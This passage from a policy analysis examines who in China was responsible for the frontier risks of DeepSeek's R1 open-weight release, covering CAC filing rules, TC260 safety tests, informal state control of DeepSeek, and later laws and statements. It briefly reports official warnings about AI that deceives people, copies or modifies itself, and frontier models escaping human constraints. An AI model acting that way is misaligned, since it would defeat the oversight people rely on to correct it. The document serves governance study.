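Local governments have probably moved in the same direction. Replacing one open-weight model with another is fairly easy once an office has servers and organised documents, and departments are meant to keep their models up to date under the October 2025 guidelines. Longgang had assembled a cluster of ten models by the end of February 2025. Few offices are likely to be using the original R1 now, although many may be running a later DeepSeek model on the equipment they bought for it. Quanzhou has promised to keep extending the use of DeepSeek until the end of 2027, but its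 plan specifies only a "suitable version".

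## Who in China was responsible for R1's risks

China's government was the only one with authority over DeepSeek before the company published R1's weights, so it alone could have stopped the release. One of its regulators, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had experience of checking chatbots, but it looks mainly at political content. There is no public sign that the CAC or any other Chinese agency tested R1 for dangerous capabilities before 20 January 2025.

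### What the CAC checks

The CAC and six other agencies issued China's main rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023. The rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company behind it must assess its safety and file it with the CAC.

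Officials can make a company close its service if it hasn't filed. In the first half of 2024, officials in Chongqing ordered several unfiled websites to stop and made a small studio close a service that offered ChatGPT, according to the lawyers Li and Xu in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*.

The details of the safety assessment come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups:

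| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the country's image | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief or gender | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy | 20 |
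| Poor answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong medical information | 20 |

A company tests its model's answers in four steps:

1. It writes at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks.
2. It draws at least 1,000 of these at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks.
3. It draws at least 300 questions from a separate set that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
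4. It draws at least 300 questions from a set that the model should answer. The model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

Some questions in the last step must be about China's political system and history, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics altogether.

Companies may run the assessment themselves, as long as the people in charge sign the report. Several chatbot companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, helped draft the requirements. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC's specialist teams have also audited companies, with a strong focus on how models answer politically sensitive questions.

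TC260 addressed frontier AI risk in one sentence, which told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The warning was fairly specific for February 2024, almost a year before R1. But TC260 attached no test to it, and the pass mark for the other risks would be far too low here, because failing one test question in ten may be tolerable when the failure is a biased answer but not when it is usable instructions for a nerve agent.

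The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese officials may have come to see chatbots as less of a political threat than social media. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan doesn't spread the way a viral post does. But if the question is about weapons, one person with a good answer may be enough to cause serious harm. A regulator concerned mainly with public opinion therefore has little reason to look for the rare answers that matter most for frontier AI risk.

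### DeepSeek's own filing

DeepSeek's service was among the 346 that had completed the filing process by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the CAC's public registers, found three DeepSeek records. Such records give the tool's name, owner, province and approval date, and sometimes a very short description. They do not include test results, so the public cannot see what DeepSeek tested or how well its models did.

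DeepSeek's chatbot had been online for more than a year when R1 came out, so its filing probably covered an earlier model. TC260 requires companies to have a procedure for repeating the assessment in-house after an important update. If DeepSeek treated R1 as an update, it could have released the model to Chinese users after testing it only in-house.

R1 might not have passed. TC260 defines a model's generated content as its raw output, before any processing, and in DeepSeek's published tests about a quarter of R1's unfiltered answers to direct questions were unsafe. On TC260's scale that would be a pass rate of about 75%, well below the required 90%. But DeepSeek wrote the questions for those tests, and they may have been harder than the ones it used for the CAC.

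A Chinese security agency may have tested R1 in secret, as AISI probably did in Britain. The CAC seems unlikely to have tested it as part of filing, because it handles too many services. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024. In 2025 there were 446, or more than eight a week, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By comparison, METR took about six weeks to publish its results on R1.

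### Whether publishing weights counts as a service

The 2023 rules do not mention model weights. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public as a service. DeepSeek was not generating text for anyone when it put R1's weights on Hugging Face, so the release probably fell outside the rules. The rules did cover DeepSeek's chatbot, to which it added R1 on the same day.

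The rules define a provider as someone who offers generative AI services through programmable interfaces "and other means". The CAC is powerful enough that it might have stretched those words to cover downloads, but it does not seem to have tried.

The CAC has more influence over what people in China do with the weights afterwards. A company can build a public service on another developer's model only if that developer has filed the model. Li and Xu explain that if the service calls the model directly, for instance through an API, it needs only a lighter form of registration with the local authorities. By the end of 2025, 435 applications had registered this way.

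Li and Xu add that an organisation that uses a model only internally does not currently have to file or register it. Most of the Chinese officials who used R1 to draft documents were therefore outside the system, as was anyone who downloaded R1 to write malware. A chatbot for residents might have to be registered.

The authorities have since made the requirements more formal without closing this gap. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that builds on TC260's document, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard still applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion. The commentary in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese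 companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

China's main new AI rule in the months after R1's release requires companies to label AI-generated content. Since September 2025, they have had to add a visible notice to the content and hidden data to the file. This may help people recognise a fake video, but someone who runs R1 on their own computer can leave the label off.

### The state's hold on DeepSeek

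Officials knew of DeepSeek before R1, though they had not treated it as especially important. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* found that the science ministry had recognised an affiliate as a "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and 2023, a status that more than 13,000 companies in DeepSeek's home province, Zhejiang, held in 2023. DeepSeek's Beijing subsidiary was also one of 30 main drafters of a planned national standard on automated decisions that use personal data. Jamestown found no evidence for online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was behind the company. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), likewise concludes that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support.

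R1 changed this relationship within weeks. *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (Osawa and Liu, 14 March 2025) reported new restrictions on the company. According to the Carnegie Endowment's account of such reports, provincial officials in Zhejiang were screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and had told headhunters to stop trying to recruit its staff. Some employees had handed in their passports because they had access to information that the government might classify as state secrets.

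In *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, The Decoder could not establish whether the travel limits came from the government or from DeepSeek's management, or how many of the company's roughly 130 employees they affected.

The pressure on the wider industry was also informal. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, but did not officially ban travel. They reportedly feared that travellers would reveal China's progress, or that the US might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the curbs spreading to top engineers at other companies. Some are told that handing in their passports is company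 policy and others that it is government guidance, and in practice there may be little difference.

These measures protect a national asset. The reported reasons for them all concern secrets, foreign investors or the loss of talented people, not what R1 might help its users do. The authorities also did not restrict the most useful information. R1's weights stayed on Hugging Face, and in September 2025 DeepSeek published a detailed account of its training method in *Nature*. Officials worried about dangerous capabilities spreading would have restricted the weights and the paper first.

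Guarding DeepSeek's staff could make the public slightly safer by accident, since people who cannot leave or change jobs are less likely to take unpublished methods to a careless competitor. But it could also keep Chinese researchers away from foreign colleagues who work on safety. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese companies, which used to have fairly wide freedom to set their own policies on frontier AI safety, may also now hesitate to do anything the Party has not signalled it wants.

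The restrictions do show how much power the state had over DeepSeek. Officials who could decide which investors met the company's leaders could surely have asked Liang Wenfeng to delay a release, even without a law on model weights, but as far as outsiders know, they didn't.

### Who addressed frontier AI risk in 2025

Chinese leaders and experts had shown some concern about frontier AI risk. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee had called for a system to supervise AI safety, but months later there was still no clear sign of a government body to run it. Part of the difficulty is that *ānquán* can mean either "safety" or "security". In Chinese AI policy it had mostly referred to controlling content until around 2023, when senior academics with government connections began to talk more about catastrophic risks such as losing control of AI.

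Four developments around the time of R1 or later in 2025 dealt with AI safety more directly:

| Date | Who or what | Contribution | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 16 Chinese companies | Safety commitments much like those that companies from around the world made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul | None, because the commitments are voluntary |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Presents itself as China's counterpart to bodies like AISI | None, though it has government support |
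| April 2025 | President Xi Jinping, speaking to the Politburo | Warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges | Not law, but a strong political signal to officials |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance on managing risks throughout an AI system's life | None, because it is guidance without penalties |

CnAISDA launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, a few weeks after R1's release. The Carnegie Endowment finds its claim to strong government support credible. This makes it useful to foreign governments that want to discuss safety with someone in China. But CnAISDA has no known power to demand a model before release, and it does not appear to have published an evaluation of R1. AISI also lacked that power, but it at least had a laboratory for testing models.

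Xi's remarks carried the most weight, because what the president tells the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, becomes a guide for ministries and provinces. Around the same time, the leadership promised to speed up work on AI laws and ethical guidelines, and Chinese policy began to refer to technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Officials who wanted to work on frontier AI risk could have taken this as permission, but others could have avoided the subject because nobody had given the job to a particular agency.

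TC260 published the first version of its governance framework in 2024 and the second on 15 September 2025. The second version replaced a fixed list of risks with an approach that covers a system's full life cycle (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). In principle, this suits open-weight models much better than the CAC's filing system does, because it can include the period before a developer publishes the weights. But DeepSeek could ignore the framework without breaking the law.

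The government also has reasons to avoid strict rules on open models. It has encouraged open-source technology since at least 2017, and its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 promotes open-source AI to other countries as an alternative to American export controls and closed models. An agency that blocked a release on safety grounds would undermine one of China's main diplomatic messages about AI. Meinhardt and colleagues saw no imminent change of policy in December 2025, though they reported that policymakers were increasingly concerned about misuse of open models.

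### Many agencies or one Party

One reading is that China had many AI regulators but none responsible for R1's most serious risks. The 2023 rules divide the management of generative AI among eight kinds of department, including those for internet content, economic planning, science, industry and policing, each acting within its existing duties. None of those duties obviously includes checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

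The lead role has also moved between agencies. The science ministry coordinated AI policy from 2017, and the CAC dominated from 2020. After ChatGPT appeared, the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), began to challenge the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment's table of recent AI policy lists the key agencies since early 2025 as "TBD" (to be decided).

The other reading is that looking for a single responsible agency applies a European idea to a country where the Party stands above every agency. The leadership did not need an AI office to discipline technology companies when it decided to do so in 2020. Regulators suspended the financial company Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute and later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The government also destroyed most of the private tutoring industry for ideological reasons. Meinhardt and colleagues think a serious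 AI accident or a threat to national security could lead the government to restrict open-weight models just as quickly.

This describes well what China can do once its leaders have noticed a problem, but it fits a model like R1 less well. Regulators could stop Ant's listing because nobody had yet traded the shares, but no order from Beijing could have recalled R1's weights after 20 January. The Party would have needed to know beforehand that a release was dangerous, which requires someone whose job is to test models and report to the leadership. In 2024 the Central Committee called for a supervision system, which suggests that it did not think Party control was enough.

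Party control also does not create a duty to answer for the result, which is the last part of ownership as defined here. Politicians in London and Brussels answer to parliaments for AISI and the AI Office. No Chinese official seems to have said publicly whether anyone had assessed R1's capabilities, or who would have been at fault if the model had proved dangerous.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was responsible for managing the risk that DeepSeek's chatbot would produce forbidden political content, and it had the power to do so. The Chinese state also had more power over DeepSeek than any European government did, but no agency had a clear duty to use that power to address frontier AI risk.

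### Promises of a law in November 2026

The NDRC said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). A law could have the force that the September 2025 framework lacks. But China's leadership had made a similar promise in April 2025, and the country had earlier put off a comprehensive AI law so that its companies could catch up with American ones.

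Which agency leads the work may also matter. The NDRC's main job is economic development, and it gained influence over AI policy partly by keeping new rules from hurting business. It might write a more practical law than the CAC would, with less about political content, but it would also have reasons to protect the open-model industry from costly tests.

That month *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative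 Chinese outlet.

An essay in *Qiushi* has no legal force, but officials read the journal to learn what the Party considers important. In early 2025, a Chinese regulator who wanted to delay an open release because of a possible loss of control would have had little official language to cite. A regulator could now cite such language, but would still need a legal basis for the delay. Unless the promised law covers publishing weights as well as services for the public, DeepSeek can release its next model the way it released R1.
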